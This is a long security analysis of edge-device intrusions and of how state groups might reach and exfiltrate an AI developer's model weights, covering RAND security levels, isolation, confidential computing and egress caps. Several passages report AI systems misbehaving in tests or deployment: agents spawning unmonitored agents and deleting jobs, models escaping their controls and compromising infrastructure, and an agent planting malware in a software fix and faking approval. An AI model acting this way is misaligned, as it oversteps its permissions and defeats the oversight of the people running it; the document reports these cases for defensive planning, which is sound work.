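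Keeping vCenter off the internet made no difference to this attack. Hiding the support appliance would have stopped the original entry, but that is difficult because employees may need help from anywhere. Like a VPN's user gateway, the appliance has to accept connections from unpredictable addresses. An owner could require company laptops to connect through WireGuard or an access broker first, but employees whose connection has failed would then be unable to reach the help desk.

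BeyondTrust also sells the product as a cloud service, which moves the exposed code to the vendor. In December 2024 the US Treasury, which used the cloud service, reported that Chinese state hackers had stolen a key that secured it and used the key to reach Treasury employees' computers.

The support appliance is neither a VPN nor a firewall, so an organisation that had replaced its VPN with zero-trust access and isolated its firewalls' management interfaces would still have been vulnerable if it had left the appliance online. To get the full benefit, organisations need to find every system on their network boundary that responds to connections from anyone on the internet, including products other departments bought for other purposes.

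Isolating vCenter inside the network would probably have limited the damage more than anything done at the boundary after August. If vCenter had accepted connections only from a jump box, attempts to run the exploit from the Linux appliances would have failed. The intruders would have had to take over the jump box first, which is an ordinary computer that can run endpoint detection. Broadcom offered no workaround for the flaw itself, so for more than two months this kind of restriction was one of the few defences available.

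Attackers commonly move from an edge device to the VMware servers. In *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day*, Zorz (2026) quotes the security firm CrowdStrike as saying that Warp Panda, another name for a Chinese group or set of groups, typically enters through internet-facing edge devices and then moves to vCenter. The group also used a previously unknown flaw in VMware's server software, which Broadcom fixed in July 2026. Its use of the flaw left gaps in the record of its actions. An owner who isolates vCenter therefore has to keep independent records of who connects to it, because the VMware servers' own logs may be incomplete.

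### Fire Ant's unexplained entry

Investigators sometimes cannot establish how an intrusion began. In August 2026 the incident-response firm Sygnia reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Fire Ant had taken control of a victim organisation's large Cisco routers and the servers that check administrators' logins to network equipment. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026) says Sygnia did not identify how the group first got into the router.

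The group copied traffic passing through the routers and collected administrators' passwords from the login servers. It also altered the routers to suppress most log messages and hide its changes from anyone inspecting the configuration. Sygnia's investigation started from a mistake in this concealment, an active network tunnel with no record in the router's configuration.

A router has to carry traffic to and from the internet, but strangers do not need access to its administrative services. It is unknown whether restricting that access would have stopped Fire Ant. It would have if the group came in through an exposed administrative service, but not if it used a stolen administrator password from inside the network. An internal route is plausible because the group started with VMware systems and then moved into network equipment in the intrusions that Sygnia described in 2025, but those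 intrusions do not show how it got into this router.

Central logging, which the allied guide recommends, would have helped little here because Fire Ant stopped the routers from sending the revealing messages. Defenders need a second source of evidence that does not depend on the router, such as traffic records from neighbouring equipment or regular comparisons of the router's software with a trusted copy.

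Fire Ant scanned connected networks, including critical infrastructure, and tried to connect to them, but Sygnia found no confirmed break-in there. The separation between the networks may have stopped the group, but the investigators may also have caught it early, or it may have hidden a success. Hardware keys for administrators would have made captured passwords less useful if the equipment checked the keys itself rather than relying on the login server that the group controlled.

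### Cloudflare's stolen tokens

Cloudflare had no conventional VPN to remove. It protects its own systems with the zero-trust access it sells, and its staff log in with hardware keys. In October 2023 intruders broke into the customer-support system of Okta, Cloudflare's identity provider, and obtained Cloudflare credentials. Cloudflare changed most of them, but says it missed one access token and the credentials of three service accounts because it believed they were not in use.

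A service account belongs to a program, and an access token lets the program connect without a person present to touch a hardware key. Whoever holds the token can therefore often use it from another machine. From 14 November 2023, intruders used a stolen token to pass through Cloudflare's access gateway, then used a service account to log in to its internal wiki and bug-tracking system. They returned on 22 November, set up lasting access to the server behind those systems and reached the company's source code.

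Cloudflare's security staff noticed the intruders on 23 November and shut them out the next day. The intruders had viewed 120 code repositories, and Cloudflare treated 76 of them as stolen. Many concerned network configuration, remote access and identity management, so the intruders were apparently looking for a way further in. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, which investigated separately, found no sign that the intruders had reached customer data or Cloudflare's global network. Cloudflare thought the intruders were probably working for a state.

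Removing exposure did not keep the intruder out, because the gateway worked as designed and accepted a valid credential. Cancelling the four credentials in October would have prevented the entry. A token that expired after a few days, or worked only from its own program's address, would probably have prevented it too. Zero-trust access makes such credentials more important to an intruder, because there is no longer an appliance to attack.

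Cloudflare credits its access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys with limiting the intruders' movement. It sells some of these tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its account describes specific failed attempts by the intruders, such as one to get into a console server at a São Paulo data centre that was not yet in service. The clean-up was still large. Cloudflare changed more than 5,000 credentials and restarted every machine in its global network because it could not safely assume that the limits had held.

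The same weakness exists in other cloud services. CrowdStrike reports that Warp Panda also enters Microsoft 365 accounts with stolen session tokens, and sometimes registers its own device as the second login factor.

### What case reports leave out

These cases cannot show how often removing exposure works, because almost all published cases are failures of defence, whatever the defence. An organisation that hid its VPN in 2023, and so escaped the Ivanti attacks, had nothing to report. Its firewall may have discarded the intruders' packets without anyone noticing.

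Differences in detection can even make the safer option look worse. Suppose a state group attacks 100 organisations with exposed VPNs and gets into 30, then attacks 100 behind access brokers and gets into 10. If investigators discover only a fifth of the VPN intrusions, because the appliances keep poor logs, but four-fifths of the others, six VPN cases and eight broker cases become public. Brokers would then look slightly worse, although the organisations behind them suffered a third as many break-ins.

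Other biases run in the opposite direction. Security firms have good reason to publish zero-days, which attract attention and affect many customers, whereas a stolen password rarely interests anyone outside the organisation. Lumen found its victims by watching traffic from one relay network, so its cases are weak evidence about intruders who used other infrastructure. MITRE and Cloudflare published unusually full accounts of their own mistakes, but many private victims have no duty to publish anything.

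Investigators also attribute the attacks, usually by comparing tools, infrastructure and targets with earlier cases, and they often acknowledge the limits of this method. Sygnia says that Fire Ant strongly resembles the Chinese group UNC3886 but does not equate them, and Talos links its case to Volt Typhoon only through shared infrastructure. Groups that share relays or buy exploits from the same supplier can look like one group, so seven cases may involve fewer or more separate attackers than their names suggest. Misattribution matters less for the question of exposure, because a firewall that blocks unknown addresses does so whoever is using them.

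Subject to these limits, the cases support a fairly definite ranking. Taking systems off the internet has the clearest benefit for management interfaces and for VPNs whose owners can give users other software. The benefit is smaller where outsiders or distant machines must connect, and there is none where the intruder already has a valid credential or a position inside the network.

| Case | Entry point | Could the owner have removed the exposure? | What limited the damage, or would have |
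|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, 2023–24 | Ivanti VPN, from the internet | Yes, by hiding or replacing the VPN; this would have stopped the entry | Separation from the corporate network limited it; isolated VMware management would have limited it further |
| CISA, 2024 | Ivanti VPN, from the internet | Probably, although outside companies may have needed access | Detection within days, and encrypted data whose keys were elsewhere |
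| Cloudflare, 2023 | Stolen token accepted by the zero-trust gateway | No exposed VPN to remove; cancelling the token would have stopped the entry | Access controls, hardware keys and detection within ten days |
| Cisco SD-WAN controllers, reported 2026 | Controller login, probably from the internet | Mostly, by admitting only branch offices; an intruder could still have come through a branch | Independent monitoring of the controller and prompt replacement of its keys |
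| Firewalls, October 2026 | Management interface, from the internet | Yes, at little cost; this would have stopped the entry | Firewall accounts with no access to the company directory |
| Fire Ant, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; administrative services did not need to be public | Hardware keys that the equipment checks itself, and logs from a source other than the router |
| VMware vCenter, 2026 | BeyondTrust support appliance from the internet, then vCenter from inside | With difficulty for the support appliance; vCenter did not need to be exposed for the attack to work | A jump box as the only route to vCenter |

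## Threat models: ways into an AI developer's network

Intruders compromised systems at MITRE and CISA through VPN appliances that the two organisations probably could have hidden from the internet. Companies that train the most capable AI models seem to rely less on such appliances and more on rented computers, login services and outside workers. A state group that wants to steal their models can try to get in through any of these.

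### A network on rented computers

OpenAI's network is more spread out than that of a typical manufacturer, which has a head office, a few branches and a server room behind a firewall and a VPN gateway. According to OpenAI's job post *Principal Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, the team is responsible for clusters of GPUs (the chips that do most of the calculation in training), data centres, storage and infrastructure at several cloud companies. Another OpenAI post, *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering*, covers the login and permission systems that protect model weights and customer data across those clouds. No single firewall separates all these places from the internet, so access depends largely on the login system.

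OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an earlier stage. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the research clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft's identity provider Entra ID checked logins and flagged unusual ones. Kubernetes, the software that distributes work across the machines, limited what each user and program could do and separated parts of the network.

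Anthropic also rents computing capacity from several companies. The investors' website inter.capital lists contracts with Amazon, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and with SpaceX, which charges $1.25 billion a month for two clusters. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that the company sells its main models both directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so they probably have few of the old branch-office links and unsupported firewalls that BOD 26-02 orders federal agencies to remove. Google and Meta, which also train frontier models, have much older and larger networks, though Google moved its staff away from VPNs with BeyondCorp.

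### How employees connect

Anthropic's report lists ten controls around model weights, several of which govern how employees connect. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights. Employees use hardware keys that respond only to the genuine login page, so a fake page cannot collect a usable login. Holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems also reject requests from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials.

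OpenAI builds some comparable services itself. Its job listing *Principal Software Engineer, Infrastructure Security* mentions login systems, policy enforcement and secure proxies. If employees reach those proxies directly from the internet, the proxies are edge devices, like Google's Access Proxy.

Neither company appears to have published which firewalls it owns, whether it still runs a VPN gateway, or which of its systems can be reached from the internet. Anthropic's list of controls includes no VPN or appliance, but this is weak evidence that it uses none, because a careful company would not tell attackers which product to study.

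Anthropic's rule about approved locations makes this gap more important. Employees at home rarely have a fixed IP address, so their traffic probably has to pass through something that does, such as a VPN gateway or an access broker. If an intruder controlled the gateway or broker, their requests would come from an approved location. Anthropic's separate device check might still stop them, provided that each laptop's identifying key never leaves the laptop.

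### Outside workers and AI agents

AI developers also give limited access to many people they do not employ. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them.

Permission to chat with a model gives an attacker much less than a login on the internal network, but it can be a first step towards one. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, describes how contractors at data-labelling vendors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program use a service. The key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic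 contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had reached weights or customer data.

AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, also need access. OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity and Access Platform* lists permissions for agents among the manager's duties. An agent that repairs software may read web pages, download other people's code and hold its user's credentials. A page can contain text that the agent mistakes for instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A firewall that refuses all inbound connections doesn't block the attacker's text, because it arrives over a connection that the agent opened.

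Even the companies that make AI agents do not always supervise them fully. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and outdated instructions caused it to start further agents without permission checks. Automated monitoring covered none of them, and the company found out because one agent deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody had hijacked these agents, but an attacker who did could also have acted without permission checks or automated monitoring.

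Banning agents may not help much. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that refusal leads employees to adopt agents in secret, which leaves the company with no records of what the agents do. A developer can instead limit which outside addresses an agent may contact and give it credentials for only one task. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that, in tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got past the controls around them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. The models also compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

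### Six routes to a foothold

Anthropic's threat model groups attacks into six categories, some of which, such as data exfiltration, happen after entry. For entry alone, grouping attacks by what the intruder takes over is more useful.

| Route | Taking devices off the internet | Zero-trust access | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | Blocks direct attacks on the developer's own devices | Replaces the VPN but exposes the broker's code | Patches, once they exist |
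| Stolen logins and sessions | No effect if the service remains reachable | Device checks may block the thief | Hardware keys, short sessions, approved locations |
| Employees' computers | Almost no effect | Little effect on entry, but limits what the intruder can reach | Approved-software lists, endpoint detection |
| Suppliers and cloud providers | Helps only if the supplier does it | Restricts suppliers' staff to named applications | Contract terms, encryption with the developer's own keys |
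| Software packages | No effect | No effect on entry | Code review, fixed versions, isolated build machines |
| Insiders | No effect | Limits each person's access | Vetting, approval by a second person |

Hardware keys do not stop a thief from using a stolen access token. The intruders at Cloudflare used one. Affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group took 2,100 cloud access tokens from 40 corporate customers in 34 hours, according to CyberScoop. At that rate, about one a minute, a thief using automated tools has plenty of time to exploit a token that lasts an hour. Rejecting tokens used from unfamiliar networks or devices is a stronger defence than shortening their lifetime.

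An intruder with malware on an employee's laptop can often pass those checks, because the requests come from the right device and address, under the right name. Anthropic allows only approved software to run on employee devices, which should stop most ordinary malware. But engineers regularly run new code, and if the approved software includes the programming language Python, the system may not examine each script that Python runs. Endpoint detection on the laptop may still catch the intruder.

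Software packages are pieces of code, often free, that programmers download instead of writing their own. An attacker who slips malware into one can reach every organisation that installs the altered version. An AI agent attempted this in July 2026 during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access and removed its normal safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, the agent registered accounts through an anonymising network and submitted a real bug fix containing a hidden malware installer, but to the wrong project. It then used another account to make the change look approved.

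If a developer's build machine, the computer that assembles its software, had installed such a package, the malware could have run inside the network and connected outward without the attacker ever sending a packet to the developer's firewall. A company can protect itself by using only versions it has already examined, though this delays genuine security fixes. It can also build software on machines that hold no valuable credentials and can connect only to approved addresses.

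Insiders start with legitimate access. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that people have applied for jobs under false identities and that state-backed groups could put pressure on employees, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community to watch for such risks among its staff, and OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. A spy hired as an employee has an approved laptop and a hardware key, so developers also need to limit what any one employee can reach.

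### Attempts and intrusions so far

The clearest public example of a suspected state group targeting a frontier developer involved email. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a group it thought was based in China, had emailed employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The emails had an attachment containing malware that could have given the group control of an employee's computer. OpenAI said its existing controls had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes.

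Operation Aurora, the 2009 attack that prompted Google to build BeyondCorp, also began with employees' computers, which the hackers compromised through a zero-day in Internet Explorer. Google was not yet training frontier models, but the case shows a state-linked group using a zero-day without attacking an appliance.

Two other intrusions at OpenAI are not known to have involved a state. In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum and took details of the company's technology. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual, and the public accounts do not explain how the person got in. In September 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break in and reached OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They did this as part of security testing, but a state group could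 use similar tools for longer.

These cases are too few to show which route states prefer, and phishing emails are easier to discover than intrusions on appliances.

The developers' own statements are better evidence of what they expect to stop. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 controls that start at the initial entry point and are aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. The February 2026 risk report explicitly excludes state programmes that target Anthropic through new chains of flaws or by recruiting insiders, and says that stopping them would take more investment than the company has yet made. According to ai.rud.is, the August report repeats the exclusion for states and sophisticated insiders and says that no frontier developer meets that standard.

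Outside reviewers have reached a similar view. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels devised by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Level three is meant to stop attackers without state backing. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report. Anthropic's objection casts more doubt on the exact rating than on the general conclusion, which agrees with the company's own.

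Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants both companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that this could slow model development. OpenAI argued in 2024 that models have to be accessible online to be useful, even for research (The Decoder, *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*). That is a good reason to keep customer services online, but a weaker one to let training machines exchange data with the wider internet.

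### Appliances that belong to landlords and suppliers

An AI developer can take all its own edge devices off the internet and still depend on other companies' devices. The operator of a rented data centre has routers and firewalls, and may have a VPN that technicians use to manage power, cooling and the network. A labelling vendor has an office firewall. CISA could order federal agencies to disconnect their Ivanti VPNs within two days, but a developer can demand this of a data centre operator only if the contract allows it. The developer may not know which products the operator uses.

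Anthropic warned in its August report, according to a summary by ai.rud.is, that the attack surface grows as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security. A large cloud company probably protects its network better than most tenants could, but a newer operator that is building quickly may not. The concern is realistic, since Dutch military intelligence has already reported Chinese access to routers at smaller hosting companies.

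The harm an intruder can do from a landlord's appliance depends on what the appliance connects to. A router that carries only traffic encrypted by the developer reveals which machines communicate and how much they send, but not the contents. Access to a management network is more dangerous because the network may connect to the remote-control ports built into servers. Technicians use these ports to restart a machine or reinstall its software without logging in to its operating system. If the landlord's VPN connects to that network, a zero-day in the VPN could give an intruder a foothold on the developer's machines.

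The developer can prepare by treating the landlord's network as hostile. It can encrypt traffic between its own machines and require each server to prove which software it started with before releasing any keys to it. OpenAI's job post for a principal software engineer lists this check, known as attestation, among its security components. A contract can require the landlord to isolate the remote-control ports and report intrusions promptly. The developer can also search public scanning services for a supplier's exposed login pages, though it will find only devices it can link to the supplier.

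Suppliers' mistakes can also expose outside systems to a developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfigured test environment at another company gave Claude models access to the internet. The models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, then got into real computer systems. These incidents could have happened even with a perfect firewall around Anthropic's own network.

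### What happens when one route closes

Suppose a state group has a 30% chance per year of entering a developer's network through an appliance, 20% through stolen logins, 15% through suppliers and 15% through employees' devices. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out software packages and insiders. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 40%, so the chance of at least one entry is about 60%.

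| Situation | Appliance | Logins | Suppliers | Employee devices | At least one entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four routes open | 30% | 20% | 15% | 15% | about 60% |
| Appliance removed, attackers do not adapt | 0% | 20% | 15% | 15% | about 42% |
| Appliance removed, attackers shift effort | 0% | 28% | 20% | 20% | about 54% |

Removing a 30% route lowers the total by only about 17 percentage points, because in some years the group would also have got in another way. If the group moves the saved effort to the other routes, the reduction shrinks to about six points. If the three remaining routes all rose to 26%, the total would not fall at all.

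State groups do change routes. Armory Castle, for example, moved from Ivanti's VPNs to BeyondTrust's support appliance. AI may make such changes easier. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) finds that publicly available tools now automate each stage of an attack, and CyberScoop reports that two Chinese students in the same investigation used an automated system to find more than a dozen potential zero-days in a month.

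Attackers still face difficulties when they switch routes. A team that specialises in attacking firewall software cannot immediately recruit one of the developer's employees, and malware on a laptop is more likely to trigger an alarm than malware on an appliance. Closing the appliance route could therefore help defenders notice the next attempt. The calculation leaves out this benefit because it counts only entries.

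Treating the routes as independent is also a simplification. A group skilled enough to break into an appliance is probably also better than average at stealing logins, so successes by different routes will tend to fall in the same years. In the extreme case, where every success by a less likely route coincides with one by a more likely route, the total chance of success is only 30% with the appliance and 20% without it, before accounting for any shift in effort.

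The result also depends on how much the developer already relied on appliances. If it had moved most access to cloud services and its appliance route was 5%, the total would be about 45%, and removing the last appliance would lower it to 42%. The supplier route might then deserve more attention, because it includes the landlords' appliances. Eight suppliers with a 2% chance each would together produce the assumed 15%, and sixteen would produce about 28%.

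A developer can limit substitution by strengthening the other routes at the same time. In the example where attackers shift their effort, halving the chance of entry through stolen logins from 28% to 14% would lower the total chance of entry from 54% to 45%. Halving the chance for each of the three remaining routes would lower the total to about 30%.

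## Threat models: from a foothold to the model weights

To steal a model, an intruder who controls an AI developer's VPN gateway or an engineer's laptop must still find a copy of the weights, read it in unencrypted form, and get a very large file out of the network before anyone stops the transfer. Defences at these stages work even after a zero-day has breached the network boundary.

### Where the copies are

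*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, use by the developer's own staff, the public-facing service, and installations that another organisation runs. In practice, there are therefore copies of the model in at least five kinds of place.

| Place | Why it holds the weights | Main difficulty |
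|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | The chips update the weights and regularly save them in case of a failure | Saved versions accumulate |
| Storage systems | They keep finished models, saved versions and backups | An administrator can copy many files at once |
| Inference servers, which run the finished model | They need the weights to produce every answer | They must constantly send data out |
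| Research workspaces | Researchers adapt the model or study its internal workings | New code runs there all the time |
| Partners' clouds | Cloud companies rent out computers and resell the model | Another company controls the underlying machines |

Inference servers are probably the hardest to lock down. A large model does not fit on one chip, so a group of chips shares each copy, and a popular service needs many groups. Each group normally holds the weights unencrypted while it answers requests from outside users, and an intruder can try to hide stolen data in the answers.

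A developer can avoid some of these copies by not selling a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had no current plans to release its strongest model externally. Such a model doesn't need servers for customers, but it still needs training clusters, storage and inference servers for the staff and AI agents that use it. Some of this hardware may be in rented data centres.

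### Management equipment behind the boundary

Some internal systems have the same weaknesses as edge devices and also control many other machines. One is VMware's vCenter, which the group Armory Castle attacked from inside a victim's network. Many AI clusters do not use virtual machines, but their scheduling software gives its administrators similar control, letting them start a program on any server in the cluster.

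The remote-control port in a server belongs to a management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board that works even when the server is switched off. An intruder could use the controller to start the server with their own software, and endpoint detection in the server's normal operating system would not be running. In June 2025 CISA added a login bypass in MegaRAC, controller software that several server makers use, to its catalogue of exploited flaws.

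Storage consoles can instantly copy whole volumes and send the copies to another site. An intruder who controls one could take the weights without touching any server that uses them, although the copy is useless if the files are encrypted and the keys are elsewhere. If the internal firewalls are the same product as the boundary firewall, one zero-day could compromise both.

Internal equipment is much easier to hide than a user gateway, because travelling employees and customers don't need to reach it. A jump box can be the only way in. The remaining weakness is the accounts used by administrators and by the automated programs and AI agents that do much of their work. An intruder who takes over one of these accounts can reach the equipment through the jump box.

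### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* gave developers a common scale for deciding how many security precautions they need. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from frontier AI companies. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights. These fall into nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. A zero-day in a VPN gateway falls under only a few of the 38 vectors.

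RAND divided attackers into five classes by their resources. With the experts' help, it scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high) how likely an operation by each class was to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company. Eight vectors were feasible only for one or both of the two strongest classes. RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

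| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of network measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Commercial network security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | A record of every network device; internal traffic encrypted by default |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights; checks on every device that joins the network |
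| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated weight storage; a hardware limit on outgoing data |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights, except those in production use |

Each of RAND's first four security levels requires the next stage of CISA's four-stage model of zero-trust maturity. RAND's summary of the measures doesn't list taking VPNs or management pages off the internet separately, but it calls aggressive reduction of the attack surface the key theme of level three. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". At level four, the reachable code must be small enough for people to review all the critical parts, often by hand.

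RAND also assumes that some defences will fail, and asks for two independent layers at level three, four at level four and eight at level five. If an attacker had a 30% chance of defeating any one layer, the chance of defeating every layer would be 9% with two layers, about 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. Two firewalls with the same flaw, or four systems that trust the same identity provider, may amount to a single layer.

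These levels are based on expert judgement rather than tests, and the experts disagreed most about state attackers. Some thought the level-three measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that level five was not yet possible, and that standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

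### A draft standard for level five

The most detailed attempt to define level five since then comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrate their first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, on measures a developer has to plan years ahead, such as those for buildings and chips. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

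Under the draft, the most sensitive models stay on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building. Only tested and signed software may run in an enclave, so researchers cannot log in and try out code. AI agents run their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. Hardware caps the data that can leave an enclave, and people carry anything larger on encrypted disks.

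This removes the VPN, the cloud access broker and the customer-facing server from the path to the weights. It also stops the developer from selling the model over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because their main case is a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. They expect such a company to earn more from using the model internally than from selling it to customers.

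Even this network has something like edge devices, the encryptors on links between its buildings, and a flaw in one could give a state group a way in. The draft therefore requires at least two encryptors from different suppliers, one behind the other, so that one zero-day is not enough. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even this can protect a long-distance link from a state. If it cannot, developers may be unable to train one model across several sites, because chips in different buildings would have to exchange updates by courier.

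An isolated system still needs training data, software and replacement parts from outside, and any of them can carry an attack. The draft requires developers to quarantine outside data until it passes screening, but concedes that current screening methods do not work well against sophisticated attackers. It is also doubtful that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The Institute for Progress (IFP) had already published a proposal for a national effort to reach level five.

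Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though this does not mean that either company has agreed to follow it. Some of its measures would also help a developer that stays connected to the internet.

### Fewer copies and a second approval

Deleting unnecessary copies is the simplest of these measures. Suppose a developer keeps the weights in ten places, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of letting an intruder read them. The chance of at least one such breach in a year is about 18%, compared with about 6% for three places. The gain could be larger in practice, because a forgotten copy in an old research workspace is probably the worst protected. RAND warns that one such copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

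Developers can also reduce the number of people and programs with permanent permission to read the weights. Some of RAND's experts said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A partial solution is to let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them. For example, instead of opening the file, a researcher can have a tightly restricted program run an experiment and return the result.

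Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree to any request to copy or move the weights. A weak version uses a web application to record both approvals and release the file, so an intruder who controls the application can bypass the approvals. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography. The developer can split the decryption key between two people so that neither half works alone. The intruder then has to compromise both people's devices or trick the second person into approving a false request.

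Two-person approval does not suit routine operation. If an inference server fails overnight, its replacement has to load the weights without waiting for two employees to approve it, so some program needs permanent permission to fetch them. That program's credentials are as valuable to an intruder as the service-account credentials stolen from Cloudflare were. A developer can limit the damage by accepting them only from specific servers whose running software it has verified.

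### Encryption while the model runs

Encrypting stored weights protects them from a thief who copies a disk, and encrypting network traffic protects them on the way to a server. Neither protects them once the server has decrypted them to run the model. Confidential computing aims to close this gap by moving decryption into a protected part of the chip. In outline, it works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it records what software it has loaded and signs the record with a key that its maker built in.
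2. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the software with an approved list.
3. If both are in order, the key server sends the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can decrypt.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside its own protected memory. The rest of the server handles only encrypted data.

If confidential computing works as intended, an intruder who takes over the virtualisation manager, the server's operating system or its management controller cannot read the weights. The developer also does not need to trust its cloud provider as much. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though RAND considered it too immature for production in mid-2024.

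By March 2026 the hardware still fell short of the draft standard. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory, instead of controlling it themselves. Chip makers don't claim that their hardware withstands physical tampering. Current designs also don't stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations to reveal the weights. An intruder who gets a malicious program onto the approved list doesn't need to break the encryption.

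### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time, even if an intruder has already found and decrypted the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network, whatever flaw they used.

This defence suits model weights because they are large and therefore slow to send. Two terabytes of weights is 16 trillion bits, which would take about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits per second, the speed of a modest office connection. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days.

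| Limit on outgoing data | 2 terabytes | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days | 1.9 days |

The times assume that the intruder can use the whole allowance. Legitimate traffic normally uses part of it, and if the intruder displaces that traffic, customer complaints may reveal the intrusion.

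An inference service also has to send out its answers, which limits how low the cap can go. Greenblatt argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that a company might still be able to set a low enough cap, depending on how much data its servers send out compared with the size of the model. Text is compact, and a developer can compress it further or avoid sending out the model's intermediate reasoning. Images, audio and video need far more capacity. RAND's experts also disagreed sharply about output limits, with some calling them an extremely useful tool that would hardly affect customers and others calling them ineffective and harmful to the service.

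A device separate from the servers has to enforce the cap. If the cap is only a firewall setting, an intruder with a zero-day in that firewall can remove it. RAND's level four and the draft standard both specify hardware enforcement.

### Compression, extra exits and patience

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thief could compress model weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss, enough to cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. A thief can compress the weights far more than a company would for normal use because the thief can repair a damaged copy later with some further training, while the company needs the compressed model to run well immediately.

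The 16-fold compression figure is better supported than the 100-fold one. It comes from a complete test, including the repair, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The evidence for the highest ratios is mostly how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals. The ratios are also measured against weights stored at full size. Companies often run models already compressed by a factor of two to four, so a thief who finds a 2-terabyte working copy may not be able to shrink it as much. Compression would also take computing time inside the victim's network, where monitoring might detect it.

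In Brown and colleagues' model, defenders have a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft on any day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a hypothetical *p* of 1%, a theft lasting 185 days succeeds about 16% of the time. If compression shortens it to 12 days, it succeeds about 89% of the time. The cap therefore depends on good monitoring, and defenders cannot count on a constant daily chance of detection if the intruder has found a blind spot.

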